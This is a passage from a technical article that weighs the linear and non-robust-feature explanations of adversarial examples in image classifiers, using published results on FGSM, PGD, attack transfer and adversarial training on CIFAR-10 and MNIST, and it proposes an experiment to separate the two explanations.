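where the λs are the variances of the samples along D perpendicular directions. If the samples vary equally in ten directions and not at all in the others, the ratio is 10. The other estimate compares each sample's distances to its two nearest neighbours. With a limited number of samples it comes out too low when the true dimension is high, so the researchers treat it as a lower bound for networks.

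| Set of 32 × 32 colour images | Participation ratio | Nearest-neighbour estimate |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 photographs of one class | about 10 | about 20 |
| Standard WideResNet-28-10 | about 3,060 | at least 500 |
| CLIP, for "a photo of a cat" | about 2,650 | at least 412 |
| Most robust networks tested | about 250 | about 150 or more |

CLIP learned to match images with captions from a massive dataset, so the result isn't limited to networks trained on CIFAR-10's labels. Salvatore and colleagues call the gap exponential misalignment, because volume typically grows exponentially with dimension. In their explanation, the set of "cat" images extends in nearly all 3,072 directions, so every image of a dog or airplane lies close to it.

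They illustrated this with an ellipsoid of dimension d at a random position in the space of images. The expected squared distance from a random image to the ellipsoid is about (3,072 − d)/6, plus a term that depends on the ellipsoid's size. In their simulation, the squared distance fell from about 500 for low-dimensional ellipsoids to about 50 for full-dimensional ones. A squared distance of 50 is a distance of about 7, four times the longest change that the usual ℓ∞ budget allows. The model therefore gives the right trend but doesn't explain why real attacks are so small.

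The 18 CIFAR-10 networks measured from RobustBench followed the trend. As robust accuracy rose, the dimension fell, and the squared distance from random noise to the set grew from near zero to about 600. Distances from photographs changed similarly. Most samples looked like noise, but in one network with 71.07% robust accuracy, some samples from the classes with the lowest dimensions were recognisable as horses, dogs and deer.

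The researchers argue that non-robust features alone cannot account for these results. If they could, a robust network would only need to ignore certain features, but the measured confident sets shrink as a whole. The argument has some force, because a network that ignores a feature gives the same output when that feature changes, so its confident set should extend freely in that direction instead of contracting.

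But the sampling method weakens the comparison. The samples start as uniform noise, which has a participation ratio of 3,072. If a standard network becomes confident after a tiny change, the samples remain almost pure noise and the ratio stays near 3,072. A robust network requires a much larger change. If most samples move a long way along the same few directions, those directions dominate the ratio and it falls, even if the set still extends in every other direction. The dimension and the distance may therefore both mostly measure how easily the network changes its answer.

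Salvatore and colleagues present their hypothesis as a rival to both accounts, but it describes the outcome of training better than it explains it. Photographs vary in few directions, and standard training does little to restrict how a network behaves in the others, which is also a premise of boundary tilting. The hypothesis doesn't explain why training leads the network to give confident answers when images change in those other directions.

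### Enough data to be accurate, too little to be robust

A network might also be fragile because robust classification takes more examples to learn. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) proved in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* that this holds even for simple artificial data, whatever the training algorithm or type of model. When each class follows a normal distribution in d dimensions, the number of examples needed for robustness can grow at least as fast as √d, ignoring slowly growing factors, while far fewer are enough for high clean accuracy.

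A classifier built from one training example illustrates the reason. Suppose that each of 3,072 values averages +1 in one class and −1 in the other, with a standard deviation of 3.7. A linear classifier can use a single example from the first class as its weights. Each weight is then mostly noise, but the noise cancels on new inputs, and the classifier is right more than 99.9% of the time. An attacker who can change each value by 0.5 can use the sign of each weight to choose the direction of the change. The effects then add up across all the weights, including their noise, and accuracy under this attack drops to about 2%.

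Averaging ten examples shrinks the noise in the weights by a factor of about three, which raises robust accuracy under the same attack above 99.9%. To keep clean accuracy from one example constant as the dimension d grows, the standard deviation has to grow as d^(1/4). Averaging n examples divides the noise in the weights by √n, so n must grow as √d to keep that noise constant.

This gives the linear explanation a statistical cause, because estimation noise enlarges the weights that the attacker adds up. An experiment could distinguish it from the feature account. Here the most accurate classifier is also robust, and only a shortage of examples keeps training from finding it, whereas in the dataset of Tsipras and colleagues the most accurate classifier is fragile however much data it has. The survey *It Is All About Data* (2023) concludes from several such proofs that the size of the gap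 depends on the data, so we can't use a theorem about normal distributions to work out how many photographs CIFAR-10 would need.

Schmidt and colleagues found a similar gap in experiments on image datasets, and more data also helped in later work on CIFAR-10. The best adversarially trained network on the leaderboard used 300 million images from a diffusion model, 6,000 times as many as in CIFAR-10's training set. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) compares adversarial training with zero to 50 million generated images and finds that the amount still matters, although the diffusion model's internal representations can also improve clean and robust accuracy.

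Generated images also help networks with a provable limit on how fast their output can change. *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026), a review of such networks, cites a measurement on CIFAR-10 in which each doubling of the training set raised provable robust accuracy by about 5%. Repeated doubling soon requires very large amounts of data, and the review casts doubt on whether the gains can continue indefinitely.

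Generated images are weaker evidence for the theorem than new photographs would be, because the theorem is about the number of independent examples, and a diffusion model generates images based on what it learned from existing ones. The gains also come from training methods designed for robustness. More data alone has not had the same effect on standard training. CLIP was trained on far more images than CIFAR-10 contains, and small perturbations still fool it. A shortage of data can help explain why adversarially trained networks remain well short of perfect robust accuracy, but not why standard networks have almost no robust accuracy.

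## What does each explanation predict about attacks, and which predictions hold?

The linearity and non-robust feature explanations describe the same attack on a classifier that averages thousands of weak signals, so they make many of the same predictions. The table compares them on five tests. Some entries come directly from Goodfellow and colleagues or Ilyas and colleagues, and the rest follow from their arguments.

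| Test | Linear explanation | Feature explanation | Do they agree? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One gradient step or many | One step does nearly all the damage | No prediction, since a fragile feature can be linear or curved | No |
| Random noise the size of an attack | Nearly harmless | Nearly harmless | Yes |
| Transfer | Common, because networks learn similar weights | Common between networks that learn the same fragile features | Mostly |
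| Appearance | The perturbation follows the weights, whatever they look like | The perturbation contains patterns that predict the class | Partly |
| Adversarial training | Makes the network less steep or more nonlinear, with no necessary loss of clean accuracy | Usually lowers clean accuracy, because the network gives up useful features | No |

### How much damage does one step do?

If a network's loss were linear in the input throughout the ℓ∞ budget, FGSM would find the most damaging change in one step, and PGD could do no better. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) ran both attacks on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255, using a ResNet and a version with layers ten times as wide. The table gives the percentage of test images that each network still labelled correctly.

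| Network and training | No attack | FGSM | Small random change, then FGSM | PGD, 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow, standard | 92.7% | 27.5% | 19.6% | 0.8% |
| Wide, standard | 95.2% | 32.7% | 25.1% | 3.5% |
| Narrow, trained on FGSM images | 87.4% | 90.9% | 90.4% | 0.0% |
| Wide, trained on FGSM images | 90.3% | 95.1% | 95.0% | 0.0% |
| Narrow, trained on PGD images | 79.4% | 51.7% | 55.9% | 43.7% |
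| Wide, trained on PGD images | 87.3% | 56.1% | 60.3% | 45.8% |

On the standard networks, FGSM leaves about three in ten images correctly classified, and PGD leaves almost none. FGSM lowers the narrow network's accuracy by 65.2 points, and PGD lowers it by 91.9. For the wide network, the losses are 62.5 and 91.7 points. FGSM's single step therefore causes about 70% of the accuracy loss that PGD causes.

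That 70% is only a rough measure of linearity. FGSM can fail even when the ten scores are perfectly linear, because the loss gradient combines the directions towards all nine wrong classes. The best change for turning a frog into a horse may differ from the best change for turning it into a deer, and the combined change may do neither. FGSM can also succeed when the loss is strongly curved, because the changed image only has to land on the wrong side of a decision boundary.

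The random-start column shows that FGSM works better on the standard networks when it starts a short random distance from the image. The slope at the image must therefore be slightly misleading, which fits a loss surface that is rough at very small scales. On the PGD-trained networks, the random start weakens FGSM, as expected if the surface is smooth and the random change wastes part of the perturbation budget.

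Mądry and colleagues also started PGD from many random points around the same image, up to 100,000 for some images. A linear loss is highest at one corner of the ℓ∞ budget, so every run would end there. Instead, the runs ended at many separate maxima. These were about as far apart as random points in the budget, and the directions from the image to any two of them were nearly perpendicular. The loss was almost equally high at all the maxima, but it dipped along the line between any two.

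Perturbations at nearly right angles to each other can still share a linear component. Suppose two perturbations each have a cosine of 0.3 with the direction that most changes a linear model's score, and are otherwise unrelated. The cosine between them is then 0.09, an angle of 85 degrees. In a linear model with 3,072 equally large weights, each would shift the score by 30% of the maximum, or about 16 times the typical effect of random noise. So the angles alone don't rule out the linear explanation for most attacks.

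However, some of the perturbations had a negative inner product with the gradient at the original image. The tangent plane predicts that such a change lowers the loss, yet these changes fooled the network. Ilyas and colleagues cite such adversarial examples as evidence that local linearity can't be the whole explanation. The perturbations also aligned less with the original gradient as the budget grew.

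At small budgets, one gradient step does almost as well as many. Mądry and colleagues reported that the loss is then often linear enough for FGSM and PGD to find similar adversarial examples. *Make Some Noise* (2022) compares WideResNet-28-10s trained at different budgets, either with noise followed by one gradient step or with ten-step PGD. At 2/255 the two methods gave almost equal robust accuracy, 81.43% and 81.18%. At 8/255 the one-step method was three points behind (49.53% against 52.58%), and at 16/255 it was more than seven behind (25.01% against 32.50%). These networks were trained to resist attacks, which tends to make the loss more linear, so the linear approximation probably fails at smaller budgets in an ordinary network.

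The networks trained on FGSM images label those images more accurately than unaltered ones, 95.1% against 90.3% for the wide network. FGSM uses the correct label to compute its perturbation, so the perturbation can reveal the label, and the network learns to use that information. Twenty steps of PGD fool the same network on every test image. The linear explanation predicts FGSM's success against standard networks well, but it is wrong about what a network can learn from training on FGSM images.

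### Random noise and the distance to the boundary

Both explanations predict that random noise does little damage, and a flat decision boundary makes the prediction exact. Suppose that the boundary nearest to an image is flat and lies at an ℓ2 distance r. Add independent normal noise with standard deviation σ to each of the n input values. Only the part of the noise that points at the boundary matters, and that part has a standard deviation of σ however large n is. The chance of crossing is therefore

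Φ(−r/σ),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z.

For the standard ResNet-50, nearly every image has an adversarial example within a distance of r = 0.25. Random noise with σ = 0.1, or about 26 brightness levels, crosses a decision boundary at that distance only 0.6% of the time. This noise has a typical length of 5.5 in 3,072 dimensions, so an attacker can succeed with a change 22 times shorter than noise that almost always fails. The ratio follows from the number of dimensions and doesn't require the boundary to have an unusual shape.

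Fawzi and colleagues (2016) and Ford and colleagues (2019) argued along these lines that a classifier's robustness to attacks is connected to its robustness to suitably scaled noise. Ilyas and colleagues agree that the connection is natural, but object that it doesn't explain why the classifier is sensitive to noise. If a network makes some errors under moderate noise, the formula implies that a boundary is nearby, but doesn't explain why training put it there.

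We can try the formula on the digit networks of Szegedy and colleagues. Adversarial changes with a standard deviation of 0.063 across 784 pixels have a length of about 1.8. Noise with σ = 1 would push a digit across a flat boundary at that distance about 4% of the time, so nine such boundaries would produce errors on at most 35% of noisy digits. The networks actually misclassified about half of them. The two figures are close enough to make flat boundaries plausible, though noise that strong also makes digits hard for people to read, which must account for some of the errors.

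The same arithmetic explains why training on noisy images failed in the experiments of Goodfellow and colleagues. Besides the test with a random +ε or −ε, they trained a digit classifier on images with added noise drawn uniformly from between those values. FGSM then caused a 90.4% error rate, slightly higher than the 89.4% without noise in training. They pointed out that such noise often has no effect or even makes an image easier to classify.

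Training with enough noise does protect a classifier. In the earlier two-coordinate example, noise of standard deviation 0.3 adds 0.09 to the variance that the classifier learns for each coordinate. The narrow coordinate's variance rises from 0.0025 to 0.0925, and its weight falls from 40 to about 1.1. The wide coordinate's weight falls only from 4 to 2.9. Clean accuracy is 98.1%, and accuracy under an attack of length 0.2 is 95%, the same as with adversarial training. Ilyas and colleagues expected this effect because added noise should disturb non-robust features more than robust ones.

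So noise protects against attacks whose total length is comparable to the noise in a single input value. The random ±0.25 in the digit experiment could protect against attacks of length roughly 0.25, but an FGSM change of 0.25 in each of 784 pixels has a length of 7. Both explanations make the same prediction on this test, so the data can't favour either one.

### Why do attacks transfer?

Goodfellow and colleagues proposed that neural networks trained on the same task all resemble the linear classifier learned from the same data. That classifier learns nearly the same weights from different samples of the data, so a change that follows those weights should fool most networks. To fool another network, the change only needs a positive dot product with that network's gradient and a large enough ε. The proposal also explains why different networks often choose the same wrong label.

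"Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" tested whether different models choose the same wrong label. It used adversarial digits made for a deep maxout network and showed them to two shallow classifiers, a softmax classifier, whose scores are linear, and an RBF network. The softmax classifier chose the same label as the maxout network on 84.6% of the digits that both got wrong. The RBF network did so on 54.3% of the digits that it and the maxout network both got wrong. Picking one of the nine wrong labels at random would give 11% agreement.

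The higher figure for the linear classifier supports the proposal, but the comparison doesn't control for ordinary confusions between similar digits. A 4 looks more like a 9 than like a 0, so any pair of digit classifiers should often choose the same wrong digit. Goodfellow and colleagues noted that the RBF network also agreed with the softmax classifier 53.6% of the time and took this as a sign that the RBF network is partly linear, but the similarity between digits would explain that agreement just as well.

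Mądry and colleagues compared gradients, also on MNIST. Two standard networks with different starting weights had somewhat correlated gradients at the same image, but one network's gradients at two randomly chosen images were uncorrelated. If each network behaved like a single linear classifier over the whole space of images, two images with the same label would share a large part of their gradient. The networks therefore seem to share only local slopes that vary from image to image, a weaker claim than the original proposal.

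Under the feature explanation, attacks transfer because different networks learn the same fragile patterns from the data. Ilyas and colleagues tested this with five architectures. They trained each one on the next-class dataset made with a standard ResNet-50 and measured its accuracy on ordinary test images. They then trained the same architectures on ordinary images and counted how many of the ResNet-50's adversarial examples fooled each one. The architectures that learned most from the next-class dataset were also fooled most often.

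At Nakkiran's suggestion, they repeated the test with a stricter measure that counted a transfer only if the second network gave the attacker's target label. The pattern was the same, as one would expect if learning from perturbations and being fooled by them both depend on shared fragile features.

However, the comparison covers only five architectures, and resemblance to a ResNet-50 might drive both measures. The linear explanation could also account for the result, because a network with similar weights would both learn from the perturbation and respond to it. Goodfellow and colleagues said the weights are stable because learning algorithms generalise. If training on separate samples produces the same weights, those weights must largely reflect patterns in the data, so the linear and feature explanations are nearly the same on this point.

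Transfer between standard and adversarially trained networks is a sharper test. If adversarial training makes a network stop relying on fragile features, attacks on those features should stop working on it. Mądry and colleagues measured this transfer on wide CIFAR-10 networks with separate random starting weights, again at 8/255. The table gives the accuracy of the network that received the transferred examples.

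| Network that supplied the attack | Network under attack | Accuracy under FGSM | Accuracy under 7-step PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Standard | 21.3% | 0.0% |
| Standard | PGD-trained | 85.6% | 86.0% |
| PGD-trained | Standard | 80.6% | 79.7% |
| PGD-trained | PGD-trained | 67.0% | 64.2% |

Attacks generated from a standard network severely reduce another standard network's accuracy, but they lower the PGD-trained network's accuracy by less than two points from its clean 87.3%. Attacks generated from another PGD-trained network lower it by about 20 points or more. The PGD-trained network's gentler slopes can't explain this difference, because the network under attack and the limit on the size of the change are the same in both cases, and only the direction of the change differs.

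In the third row, a standard network has steep slopes and should be easy to fool, yet it keeps about 80% accuracy against attacks generated on a PGD-trained network. The two kinds of network must be sensitive to largely different directions, which the feature explanation also predicts. A defender of the linear explanation could reasonably answer that Goodfellow and colleagues proposed it for networks with standard training, and that adversarial training produces a different linear classifier. They would still need to explain which weights change, which the feature explanation already does.

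In the table, the wide network classifies 21.3% of images correctly under FGSM examples from a separate wide network, but 32.7% under examples made with its own gradient. This is odd because attacks usually do more damage when they use the target network's own gradient. They did for the narrow network, which got 27.5% correct under its own examples and 32.9% under those from another network. Part of each network's gradient may reflect roughness specific to that network, which weakens an attack on it but not on other networks. Differences between training runs could also explain the result.

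Crawford and colleagues interpreted the drop in non-transferring attacks at larger budgets as a sign that attacks switch from exploiting flaws of one network to exploiting features that networks share. Partial alignment between the networks' gradients would produce a similar drop. If two networks have equally steep slopes, equal score gaps and gradients with a cosine of 0.5, a change that follows the first network's gradient shifts the second network's score half as far as the first's. Fooling both networks therefore takes about twice the budget needed to fool the first alone.

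Their repeat of Nakkiran's retraining experiment better distinguishes between these interpretations. With next-class labels, a network trained on non-transferring examples reached only 7.8% accuracy on ordinary images, compared with 33.4% for ordinary PGD examples. Gradient alignment alone doesn't explain why a network learns something about real photographs only from the examples that transfer. If networks also store overlapping features in similar arrangements, as superposition suggests, that would give attacks another way to transfer.

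### What do the perturbations look like?

Adversarial perturbations for standard networks look like fine-grained noise. An image can be split into waves of different spatial frequencies, with low frequencies for broad areas of colour and high frequencies for fine detail. Luo (2025), in *Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks*, relates these frequencies to a network's Lipschitz constant, the largest rate at which its output can change as its input changes. A network's output could be more sensitive to fine detail than to coarse patterns, in which case an attacker would concentrate on the detail.

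The linear explanation predicts a noisy perturbation if the weights are noisy. If neighbouring weights have unrelated signs, the FGSM perturbation has the same expected energy at every frequency. In a 32 by 32 image, only about a quarter of the frequencies are in the lower half of the range both horizontally and vertically, so about three quarters of the energy goes into finer detail, which makes the perturbation look fine-grained.

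The feature explanation leads to a similar prediction, based on the statistics of photographs. By Goh's formula, a linear feature with a correlation of 0.5 needs a variance of at least 1 to survive the usual ℓ2 budget. If each pixel value has a standard deviation of 0.25, the total variance of a CIFAR-10 image is 3,072 × 0.0625, or 192. At most 192 of the 3,072 perpendicular directions, about 6%, can therefore have a variance of at least 1.

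According to Luo, the energy of natural images roughly follows a power law across frequencies, with most of it in coarse patterns. Nearly all of those 192 directions must therefore be coarse. Fine detail may still help predict the class, but a linear feature built from it will be fragile. Some coarse patterns also vary little from photograph to photograph, so low frequency doesn't guarantee robustness.

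High frequencies in a perturbation are weak evidence for either explanation, because they could come from useful fine detail, meaningless leftovers of the random starting weights, or both. Finding out requires testing whether the perturbation predicts anything, as the relabelling experiments do.

The choice of norm also affects what a perturbation looks like. Goodfellow and colleagues saw no recognisable connection between the FGSM perturbation for a linear classifier of 3s and 7s and the two digits, whereas Tanay and Griffin could see both digits in theirs. An ℓ2 attack on a linear classifier changes each pixel in proportion to its weight, while FGSM changes every pixel by the same amount. With FGSM, the change to a pixel of negligible weight at the edge of the image is therefore as visible as the change to an important pixel in the middle, so some of the noise in an ℓ∞ perturbation comes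 from the norm constraint.

Perturbations for adversarially trained networks look more like meaningful changes to the picture. Goodfellow and colleagues' analysis of logistic regression gives a linear reason for this. With labels y of +1 or −1, adversarial training minimises the average of

ln(1 + exp(ε‖w‖₁ − y(w·x + b))),

where ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute weights and b is a constant. Every weight lowers the score for the correct class by ε times its size, on every image. Weights that contribute less than that tend towards zero, which removes much of the noise. When Goodfellow and colleagues trained a maxout network on FGSM digits, its weights did become more localised and easier to interpret.

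Under the feature explanation, the patterns that survive are those that still predict the class under attack. The two-cloud model of Ilyas and colleagues shows the same effect on the gradient. Neither explanation implies that the surviving patterns look meaningful to people. That follows only if human vision also relies on patterns that small changes can't overturn, which is plausible because people hardly notice these perturbations.

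### The price of adversarial training

Goodfellow and colleagues found that adversarial training improved accuracy on unaltered digits. It lowered a maxout network's test error from 0.94% to 0.84%. A larger network had 1.14% error without adversarial training and averaged 0.782% with it over five runs. They described adversarial training as a regulariser, a method that reduces overfitting. The linear explanation does not imply that a robust network must be less accurate.

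Adversarial training lowers clean accuracy on CIFAR-10. Accuracy fell from 95.25% to 90.83% for the ResNet-50 of Ilyas and colleagues, and from 94.1% to 87.8% for Crawford and colleagues' version. The drop grows with the perturbation budget used in training. For the one-step method in *Make Some Noise*, clean accuracy was 92.51% at 2/255, 81.59% at 8/255 and 56.73% at 16/255. The feature explanation predicts this trend, because a larger budget makes more of the useful features non-robust.

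Limited network capacity also contributes to the loss of clean accuracy. Mądry and colleagues found that adversarial training lowered clean accuracy by 13.3 points in their narrow network but only 7.9 in their wide one. If the whole loss came from features that no robust classifier could use, extra width shouldn't help so much. Very small networks gave every image the same label after PGD training, although standard training worked on the same architecture. A robust boundary evidently takes more capacity to represent. Gorton and Lewis suggest that this is because a network forced to reduce superposition, the overlap between its features, has room for fewer of them.

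A shortage of data could also cause these failures, since Schmidt and colleagues proved that robust learning can need many more examples. Ilyas and colleagues think this need follows naturally from their own explanation, because a network that ignores non-robust features gets less information from each image. More data would therefore help under either explanation, but it could eliminate the gap between accuracy on clean and attacked images only if the shortage were the sole cause.

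Several results seem to narrow the gap. *A Direct Approach to Robust Deep Learning Using Adversarial Networks* (2019) used a second network to generate perturbations during training, and reported 91.08% accuracy on clean images and 44.28% under PGD at 8/256. Mądry and colleagues' wide network has almost the same accuracy under PGD and nearly four points less on clean images. But the newer method's accuracy was 28.5 points higher under FGSM (72.81%) than under PGD, compared with 10.3 points higher for the older network. A difference this large suggests a curved loss surface, on which a stronger attack might find many more adversarial examples.

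Wu and colleagues' adversarially trained transformer, one of the best recent networks, is harder to dismiss because it is slightly more accurate on clean images than the standard ResNet-50. But the two networks differ in architecture and amount of training, and a standard network with the transformer's advantages might be even more accurate. Bunzel's comparison of similar architectures still shows an average loss of 7.6 points in clean accuracy.

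A defended network that matched a standard network's accuracy wouldn't refute the feature explanation, because standard training can fail to find a robust classifier that is just as accurate. It would show only that robust features can replace the fragile ones. If defended networks remain less accurate, that supports the idea that the defense removes something useful.

Goodfellow and colleagues also expected robustness to require nonlinear behaviour, and a digit network trained by Mądry and colleagues supports this. Their robust MNIST network used only three of its 32 first-layer filters, each with a single nonzero weight. Each filter computes ReLU(αx − β), which is zero for any pixel value x below β/α, so small changes to dark pixels have no effect on its output. When the researchers built these thresholds into networks by hand, without adversarial training, PGD still fooled the networks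 on every test image. Thresholding also depends on nearly all pixels being black or white, whereas CIFAR-10 photographs contain many intermediate values. On CIFAR-10, training methods that make the loss more linear have been more successful.

### An experiment that could separate them

The explanations should predict different results in a test using the enlarged CIFAR-10 images of Simon-Gabriel and colleagues. Copying each pixel into a 4 by 4 block gives a 128 by 128 image with 16 times as many inputs and no new information. A researcher could train standard networks on both sizes and find the smallest ℓ∞ change that makes each network misclassify each test image. The researcher could then repeat the search on the larger images, requiring all 16 copies of a pixel value to change by the same amount.

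In the version of the linear explanation based on random starting weights, the sum of the absolute gradient entries is four times as large for the enlarged images. If the score gaps stay the same, the attacker needs a change only a quarter as large. The extra rule should remove this advantage, because when every copy in a block moves together, the unrelated weights mostly cancel.

The feature explanation predicts that the rule makes little difference. A pattern that varies within a block never appears in the enlarged photographs, so it can't help predict the label and isn't a useful feature. An attack on useful features must therefore change the block averages, and it should need the same ℓ∞ change at both image sizes.

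Researchers could then test only the part of the perturbation that varies within blocks on a second network with different starting weights. If it fools only the first network, it reflects what remains of that network's starting weights. If it fools both, networks share a sensitivity that they could not have learned from any pattern in the photographs.
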